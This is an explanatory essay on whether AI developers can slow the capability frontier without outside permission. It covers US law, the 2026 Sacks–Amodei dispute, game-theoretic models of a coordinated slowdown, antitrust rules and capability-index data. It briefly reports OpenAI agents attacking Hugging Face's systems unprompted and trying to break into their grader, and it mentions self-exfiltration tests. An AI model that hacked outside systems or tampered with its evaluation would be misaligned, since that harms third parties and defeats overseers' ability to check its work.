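# Whether frontier AI developers already set the capability frontier without needing external permission

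## What the claim says and what counts as permission

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They make models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the program performs well. The capability frontier is the highest level of ability that any AI system has reached at a given time. The public frontier counts only released models, and it can trail the capability frontier by months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US senators that the company held GPT-4 for more than six months between the end of training and release, in testimony collected by the research group AI Impacts (2023). The frontier's pace is how fast it moves, and its direction is which abilities improve.

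In September 2026 David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking the government for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He argued that the two companies are the frontier. On this view, developers already decide how far and how fast AI advances, and they need nobody's permission to decide differently. How much of this is true depends on which decision is meant and what counts as permission.

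### The decisions behind a model

A developer starts by securing compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. It buys chips or rents them from cloud companies, usually years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Deals of that size need sellers and investors, and either can decline. Buying chips for a data centre in the United States requires no federal licence, but the building needs local permits and a power connection.

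The company next chooses which data to use, which tasks the model will practise and which behaviour to reward. These choices do the most to set the direction of the frontier, and no US authority reviews them. Training takes weeks or months, and the company can stop it at any point. The company then tests the model, including for dangerous abilities. One test Altman described to the senators checks whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside evaluators may take part if the company lets them in, but as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, they can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

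Developers often start using a model internally before the public hears of it. Staff use it for the company's own code and research, and a model that helps build its successor can speed up progress at the frontier even if no customer ever uses it. A rule that applies only from release does not cover this stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want a record of the earlier ones that made it inevitable.

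Developers normally release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights on servers they control, so they can withdraw it later or a government can make them do so. US practice on release has moved away from the written rules. A June 2026 executive order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In the same month, a government directive halted foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took this as evidence of a missing regulatory system. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires approval but developers cannot in practice release without it.

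Some developers go further and publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. They cannot undo this. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once the weights are public, and thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The US government's power to forbid publication in advance is in doubt. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it little room to do so. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

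The table sets out who can refuse at each stage in the United States, apart from the company itself.

| Stage | Who outside the company can say no | What outsiders can do short of that |
|---|---|---|
| Buying compute | Chip makers, cloud companies, investors; local authorities and utilities for new data centres | Raise the price or delay delivery |
| Choosing what to train for | Nobody | Criticise, if they know |
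| Training | Nobody | Ask about it; a federal reporting duty ended in January 2025 |
| Testing | Nobody | Evaluators can warn, if the company admits them |
| Internal use | Nobody | Warn or publish, if they know |
| Release | The federal government, in practice, since June 2026 | Sue after harm |
| Release of weights | Possibly the federal government, within constitutional limits that courts have not settled for AI | Restrict some later uses; nobody can recall the copies |

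A court can still order a company to stop something at any stage, but only if someone brings a case with a legal basis. Some US states, the European Union and China also have their own rules.

Outside parties can refuse permission at two points: when a company buys compute and when it releases a model. The company alone decides what happens in between, when the capability frontier advances. A government that blocks a release holds back the public frontier, but the model still exists and its developer may still be using it.

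### Four kinds of outside constraint

Much of the disagreement over whether developers "need permission" comes from using one word for four different arrangements.

Prior approval means that an act is forbidden until an outside body allows it, usually by granting a licence. In written answers to the Senate, Altman listed air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields that already work this way. If the authority is slow, the developer has to wait. The authority also has to be able to judge what it is approving, which is hard when the developer understands the model better than anyone else does and may not understand it well.

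Other duties do not require approval, such as reporting a training run, publishing test results, or admitting an auditor. The company may proceed while it complies, and it can release the model if the authority reads the report and does nothing. Such duties give outsiders information that can help justify a later refusal, but they do not themselves give anyone the power to refuse. Sacks opposes an approval process but is open to some of these duties. In a Bloomberg interview that 凤凰网科技 relayed in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided the auditors were independent of the AI companies.

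Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. In principle, the prospect of paying damages makes the developer careful beforehand, and Sacks prefers liability to approval for that reason. Its known weakness is in cases where the possible harm is very large. Let *p* be the chance that a release causes a disaster, *D* the damage, and *W* the most the company could ever pay. The company expects to pay *p* × min(*D*, *W*), while society expects to lose *p* × *D*. With a 1 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage and a company worth $1 trillion, the company expects to pay $10 billion and society expects to lose $100 billion. A release that earns the company $50 billion then looks worthwhile to the company but is a bad bargain for everyone else. These figures are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that a court would always trace the harm to the model and award full damages.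 For ordinary product defects, where *D* is far below *W*, the problem disappears and liability may work well.

Control over inputs is the bluntest of the four. A supplier that will not sell chips, or a government that blocks the sale, limits how much a developer can train but has little effect on what the developer trains for. The supplier may also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having a better-paying customer. Altman saw early that governments could use this control. He told the senators that the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive chips and US power over the companies involved could let the United States set standards that other countries would have to work with.

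Strictly speaking, only prior approval counts as permission, and American developers need very little of it. But other constraints can have a similar effect. If a company must show a model to the government before release, and the government has separate legal powers to block the model, then the duty to share starts to work like a requirement to get approval. Investors and chip makers have no formal say over any model, but a developer that cannot get chips is no better off than one that cannot get a licence.

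### Three claims in one

The claim that developers already set the frontier and need no permission can mean that they are legally free to decide what to train, use and release, that their decisions determine where the frontier is, or that any one of them could slow it alone. People switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument, often without noticing, but each requires different evidence. Statutes and government orders are evidence about legal freedom, but the other two meanings are claims about cause and effect, which statutes can't settle.

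A small example separates them. Suppose only two companies, A and B, are near the frontier, and that a single scale measures ability. A stands at 100 and B at 94, and each gains two points a month. A's lead, the time B would need to reach the level A has now, is three months. The law leaves both free to stop. The frontier at time *t* is the higher of the two scores:

*F*(*t*) = max(*A*(*t*), *B*(*t*))

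If A halts development today, the frontier stays at 100 for three months, until B reaches that level. It then climbs at two points a month, as before, and a year from today it stands at 118 instead of 124. A has delayed the frontier by three months, the length of its lead, and has lost first place. If B halts instead, the frontier keeps rising at the same rate. It stays at 100 permanently only if both halt.

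So both companies are legally free, and together their decisions completely determine the frontier, but either one alone can delay it by at most three months. If there were a third company, C, at 80 points and improving at the same speed, even a joint halt by A and B would delay the frontier by only ten months.

The example assumes that A's actions do not affect B's speed, which is doubtful. If B learns much from A's released models, A's halt slows B too and the delay grows. If A's customers, engineers and chip orders move to B, B speeds up and the delay shrinks. A company with a large enough lead, such as three years, could slow the frontier alone for a long time. Whether one developer can slow the frontier therefore depends on measurable factors, above all the size of its lead, and legal freedom does not settle it.

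Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the real situation in nearly the same terms, saying that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. They argue that a company that paused while the rest continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. They also say that investors, having paid for speed, will not let the companies slow down. That seems too strong as stated. A large compute bill puts a company under heavy pressure to earn revenue, but it could do so by running existing models for more customers, and a company that has contracted for chips can still choose what to run on them. The size of the commitments shows that slowing down would be expensive, but not that investors could forbid it.

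The example also shows a gap in the companies' legal freedom. The frontier stops advancing only if A and B both halt, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Each company is clearly free to stop on its own, but whether they are free to agree to stop is disputed, and that matters more to the pace of the frontier.

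### Proposals for licensing, and the reporting rule that came instead

In 2023, three years before the 2026 dispute, the leading developer was already proposing limits on the pace of development and asking for much more outside permission than US law required. OpenAI wrote that February that outsiders might one day need to review a planned system before its training began, and that the leading projects might need to accept a cap on how fast their compute grew. In May it suggested that the main developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, with a new organisation to back the agreement, and that the largest efforts would eventually need an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

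Altman proposed a version of this at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Asked for two or three reforms, he suggested an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. In his written testimony, he asked the government to consider licensing or registration for "development and release", which would cover the middle stages where US law gives outsiders no veto today. He rejected a pause of fixed length and wanted standards that a model must meet before training.

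Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, judged Altman's licensing proposal premature, and Congress passed no licensing law.

President Biden instead used an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (30 October 2023) placed testing and reporting requirements on developers. Their legal basis, as the Mercatus Center pointed out, was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting threshold was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 145 days on 20,000 chips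 that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of that period managed in training. The order also covered suppliers of compute. A presidential message in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* describes record-keeping and reporting about foreign customers who use American cloud services, including to train large models.

None of these duties included getting approval. A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its training run but could then continue it. Even when federal rules on training were at their strictest, the company still decided whether to train.

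The rule lasted just under fifteen months, until President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also needed no vote. The June 2026 order takes up some of the same tasks, but the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes the order's aim as wider voluntary oversight of advanced models without formal licensing.

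## The September 2026 dispute: free to slow down, or unable to do so alone

Sacks was answering a request that AI companies and their staff had been making since the summer. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI systems were taking over AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces their request that the US government back international work on technical and institutional tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping.

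The signatories made a narrow request: they wanted society to have the option of buying time, and said the tools for doing so did not yet exist. They did not ask for a slowdown that July or for a licensing requirement.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list, has 1,134 signatories from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). The signatories' employers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral AI (Le360, 2026). Senior executives signed too (Nolan, 2026).

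This was not a staff revolt. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* notes that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

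An obvious objection is that the signatories build the frontier systems, and some of them run the companies, so if they think development may have to slow, they could slow it themselves. On this view, turning to Washington looks like a way to put off the decision or to get something else. The signatories answered that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

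The answer applies better to slowing down than to the tools the signatories wanted. No company can negotiate with foreign governments, so the international part of the request did need the U.S. government. But a developer can pay for research on verification, or let outsiders watch its training runs, without anyone's help. The signatories' employers could already do some of what the request called for, and one of those companies acted on it in September.

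### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents had also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

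Amodei also explains why he did not want a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter asked for one. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models do show the failures researchers need to understand. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

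His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

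Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, whatever other companies did, but it wanted others to join before it accepted limits on its pace. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, though they can report how carefully Anthropic works and would be essential for checking any later promise about speed. The limits on progress come with the agreement between companies, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

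Altman agreed within hours that the frontier needed pacing and promised evaluators similar access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, wrote that "Dario is right". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, then went beyond coordination and asked for something close to prior approval, a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block those that prove unsafe.

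Critics focused on who would gain from a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. If every company slows equally, the leader keeps its lead. Anthropic's interest in that outcome is a good reason to check its claims and to keep it from writing the rules. It has little bearing on whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from the response to a real danger.

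### Sacks's argument

Sacks replied the same weekend. The easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "is for you to agree not to build it", he wrote, in the words that Constantin quotes. Reconstructed as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs:

1. The companies calling for a slowdown are the frontier.
2. Each of them may lawfully decide not to build a more capable system.
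3. If they do not build it, the frontier does not advance.
4. Product liability and market pressure already give them reasons to be careful.
5. So they can slow the frontier now, and need neither an antitrust waiver nor an approval process.

American law supports premise 2. Premise 1 is roughly right about Anthropic and OpenAI, but it leaves out Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers who would keep going. Premise 3 is the problem, because "they" has to mean all the leading companies together, while premise 2 is about each company separately. A company that stops alone delays the frontier only by the length of its lead, so the conclusion follows only if every leading company has its own reason to slow. Nearly all of the dispute depends on whether premise 4 provides that reason.

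The word "agree" in Sacks's sentence is awkward for him because agreements between rivals not to build something draw the most suspicion under antitrust law, and in the same post he refused to have that law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The two remarks are consistent if he meant that each company should decide for itself and that their decisions would then coincide.

Sacks also questioned the developers' motives. The headline of IT之家's *美国总统科技顾问委员会主席炮轰 OpenAI、Anthropic* (2026) presents his criticism as a warning not to seek regulatory protection in the name of slowing down. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that "this is becoming a panic". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned that month with a public warning. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that Sacks suggested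 the resignation was "orchestrated". Even if he was right about the motives, the gap between premises 2 and 3 would remain.

President Trump did not want a slowdown either. Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. On 29 September he hosted the technology companies at the White House, and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can supervise itself in all of these ways without slowing development.

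By the end of September, the administration had left the companies free to slow down but encouraged them not to, and it had declined to help them slow down together.

### When slowing down pays

A company that is free to slow down may still be unable to do so alone, depending on what it would lose if its rival did not slow down too. A small table with invented numbers shows the possibilities.

Suppose that developers A and B each choose either to race or to slow. If both slow, each earns $10 billion in future profit. A company that races while the other slows gains another $3 billion by pulling ahead. A company that slows while the other races loses $5 billion by falling behind, as customers, staff and investors leave. If both race, neither pulls ahead. Racing also costs a company *k*, the amount it expects to pay itself for accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. The table gives A's profit in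 billions of dollars for three values of *k*. B's profits mirror A's.

| | *k* = 7 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A slows, B races | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A races, B slows | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Both race | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| A's best choice | Slow, whatever B does | Do what B does | Race, whatever B does |

If B slows, racing is worth 3 to A, so A slows only when *k* is above 3. If B races, racing saves A a loss of 5, so A slows only when *k* is above 5. Harm to the public counts towards *k* only up to the amount the company would have to pay.

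With *k* at 7, Sacks is right. Each company slows down out of self-interest, so no communication, trust or enforcement is needed between them. Outsiders still matter, because *k* is high only as long as courts and customers penalize careless companies.

With *k* at 4, neither company wants to cheat if both slow, because racing against a slow rival earns 9 instead of 10. But if both are racing, neither wants to be the only one to slow. Each needs assurance that the other will slow. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing earns A 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) on average and racing earns 9*q* + 6(1 − *q*), so A slows if *q* is above one half. This condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If one racing rival is enough to leave A behind, and A thinks each rival is 80 percent likely to slow, the chance that all of them do is 51 percent with three rivals and 41 percent with four. Evaluators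 trusted by every company could provide most of the assurance needed, and fines might be unnecessary.

With *k* at 1, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Both race and earn 9, though each would earn 10 if both slowed. Verification alone does not help, since a company that sees its rival slow still does better by racing. Someone has to penalize racing. A penalty between 2 and 4 raises the cost of racing to between 3 and 5, and each company will then slow if the other does. A penalty above 4 raises the cost above 5, and each slows whatever the other does.

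Rivals can sometimes penalize cheating themselves. Suppose A and B face the same choice repeatedly, and each responds to a betrayal by racing from then on. A company that breaks the deal gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later round. Cheating leaves it worse off overall if it values each round at more than two thirds of the round before, as a patient company would. Economists have long explained informal cartels this way. The threat works only if companies notice cheating quickly and later rounds still matter. If a few months of racing gave one company a permanent lead, which is the fear about recursive self-improvement, racing later would be too late to punish it.

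The two companies may also be in different positions. Suppose that *k* is 4 for both, but B is behind and would gain 6 instead of 3 by racing while A slows, because it would take first place. B then earns 12 by racing and 10 by slowing, so it races. A was willing to match a slowdown, but it races because B does. An agreement therefore has to satisfy the company that most wants to catch up, which may refuse even a sincere offer from the leader to slow down.

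### Which case is real

If slowing down benefited each company whatever its rival did, the companies would do it themselves and have little reason to ask anyone for help. To some extent they have slowed down already. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, and it paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. But it released Astra at the start of September, so these episodes are better evidence that a company can tolerate a short delay than that it would benefit from a long one.

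Amodei himself offers some support for Sacks's business case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) describes what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, caution attracts talented staff, and rivals copy it without any agreement. The same essay says that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, to act on its mission. If so, those choices did not pay for themselves. Amodei has an interest in both claims, but they are compatible, because good safety practices may attract people and customers even if moving more slowly than a rival still costs money.

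The sacrifices also show a limit of the table, which counts only profit. A chief executive who cares about avoiding a disaster may slow down at a loss, which would amount to a higher *k* in the table. How much of a loss the board and investors would accept is a separate question.

Several companies have talked as if they would match a rival. In June Anthropic's research institute said that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) examines that statement. In September Altman matched Amodei's offer on evaluators almost at once. This behaviour fits the middle column, but a company in the right-hand column would make the same offer in good faith, since it too earns more when both slow than when both race. The two kinds of company differ only in whether they would cheat if they could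 do so unseen, and public promises don't show which kind a company is. Evaluators might be able to tell, if companies let them see enough. Sacks questioned whether METR was independent enough for the job, and his doubt matters especially here because assurance works only if every rival trusts the people providing it.

Appeals without enforcement have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. The appeal collected tens of thousands of signatures but, as Felstead notes, no lab paused. Companies that expected each other to race would behave this way in either the middle or the right-hand column. But Amodei's account shows that many developers did not think a pause was worthwhile at the time, so the episode is weak evidence about companies that say they want one.

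By September 2026 the leaders did say so. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported Pachocki's statement that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Since the leaders kept going, either slowing down alone would have hurt them or their warnings were insincere. Sacks took the view that they were insincere. That explains the requests for legal protection, but it fits less well with two companies volunteering to admit outsiders who would report their failures.

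On balance, the evidence counts against the left-hand column for any slowdown long enough to matter, say several months, but it does not show which of the other two is right. If the middle column is right, companies need a way to check on each other, and if the right-hand column is right, they also need someone who can punish cheating. Both remedies require rivals to bind themselves to each other in some way, which American law hinders.

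### What antitrust law allows

The central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a textbook example, as is price-fixing.

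Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this to a joint pause. A company that pauses alone runs little risk, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement. Companies that formally agree to pause together are promising to develop and supply less, which a court could treat as a per se violation. Pacing, a shared limit on how fast models improve, is gentler than pausing but would also restrict development, so much the same reasoning should apply.

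The risk depends on how firmly companies bind themselves. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research, other developers hear of the failure, and they pause similar work too. The work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions:

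| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | More defensible than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High, with a danger of per se illegality |

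A dependable pause needs features such as firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but these would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. A company that only wants assurance about its rivals therefore runs into legal trouble as it starts to get that assurance. Anthropic's evaluators seem to be within the law as long as Anthropic's own pace does not formally depend on what they find at OpenAI. But either company would need that dependence to slow down with confidence.

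Arguing that the agreement protects the public may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous for an industry, because Congress had already chosen it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, with triple damages at stake, before a court settles the question.

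Sacks's "go ahead" gives companies little protection against that, because a presidential adviser can't make an agreement between them legal. Even if the federal government decides not to prosecute, customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

None of this obliges the government to grant the broad exemption the companies requested. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and describe how to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Felstead, who is much more sympathetic to a pause, also opposes a broad exemption. A few companies already dominate the industry, and they could use permission to coordinate on safety as cover for dividing up the market. Felstead would prefer a narrow mechanism with conditions. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into their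 guidance on collaboration among competitors, and new guidelines could specify when a court should weigh a safety pause under the rule of reason.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross certain capability thresholds. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with anyone, so it needs no exemption. The law would also provide the penalty required in the right-hand column. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress would pass one. By November, Amodei was asking for something similar. His five proposed principles for legislation included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

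## How much one developer's decision changes the frontier: the releases of November 2026

A company that slows down alone delays the frontier by about the length of its lead, so the value of acting alone depends on how long real leads are. Two releases in November 2026 show how hard that is to measure. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability that the research group Epoch AI maintains. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. At the index's usual rate of progress, a five-point gain takes about four months. Yet by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named the two models joint leaders of the index.

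### How the index works

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of ability and can no longer distinguish between the leading models once they all score near 100 percent. Models from different years therefore often have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, addresses this by linking tests through the models that took several of them. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 place both models on the same scale. Their other results then show how hard tests 1 and 3 are.

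Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the technique, called item response theory, to school testing, where pupils sit papers of different difficulty. In its basic form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, which becomes its index score, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 169 and an *α* of 0.1, GPT-6 Astra, at 169, would score 50 percent and Fable 5.2, at 174, would score 62 percent. On a benchmark with the same *α* and a difficulty of 130, they would score 98 and 99 percent, so it would barely distinguish them. Epoch AI works backward from the scores that models actually achieved, estimating the capabilities and difficulties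 that best explain all those scores together.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, when the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes about half the time. If that relation still holds, five points is a large step.

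The scores are also imprecise. In September Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model at the time, a score of 162.5, with a 90 percent range from 159.3 to 165.8. Globaia, a website that charts the index, notes that Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had them at 169 and 166. Neither company had changed anything, but GPT-6 Astra's lead had grown from two points to three.

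Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, acknowledges that Google DeepMind, one of the companies on the scale, helped fund the original work and that its researchers collaborated on it. Epoch AI has published the code and data, so outsiders can check for favouritism, and Google has rarely held the top position.

### From points to months

Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, the record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI calculated both rates by fitting straight lines to the scores of models that held the record when they came out. The line for reasoning models projected a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Part of the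 gap between its score and the projection may come from the refitting in October, since Epoch AI drew the line with scores from before that revision.

The trend turns a gap in points into a delay. Suppose one developer disappears from the index. The frontier then becomes the best score among the rest, and the delay is the time the rest need to reach the level that has gone missing. If *F* is the frontier, *R* is the best remaining score and *r* is the yearly pace, then

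delay = (*F* − *R*) / *r*

For Anthropic on 9 November, this gives (174 − 169) / 14, or 0.36 years, a little over four months. Using Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the trend, about 15 points a year since April 2024, makes little difference and gives four months.

OpenAI took eight days. The formula was wrong because it treats a rival's last published score as its current level. The 169 came from a model that OpenAI released at the start of September. The company had kept working since then, and ten weeks at the trend pace would have added nearly three points. Eight days is too short to train and test a model, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been almost ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. If *u* is the progress that a rival has made but not published, the delay is (*F* − *R* − *u*) / *r*, and a delay of eight days implies that OpenAI already had about 4.7 of the five points. OpenAI may also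 have brought its release forward because of Anthropic's, which would make the interval shorter than the real gap between the companies.

Google's autumn releases show the same unevenness. Mantell and Stewart report that its best recent model stood at 157 in early September and that Gemini 4 Argon, which went on general release on 13 October, reached 166. Google published this nine-point gain in about six weeks, whereas it would take almost eight months at the trend pace.

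### How the formula does on past records

Thirteen reasoning models held the record between September 2024 and August 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one, so OpenAI's ten are a fair test of the formula. For each of the ten, Epoch AI's list of scores and dates shows how many days passed before another developer released a model at least as good, and the formula gives the number one would have predicted on the day of release.

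| OpenAI's record | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Predicted days | Actual days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 173 | 130 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 196 | 104 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 216 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 44 | 161 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 42 |
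| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 52 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 93 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 151 | 47 |

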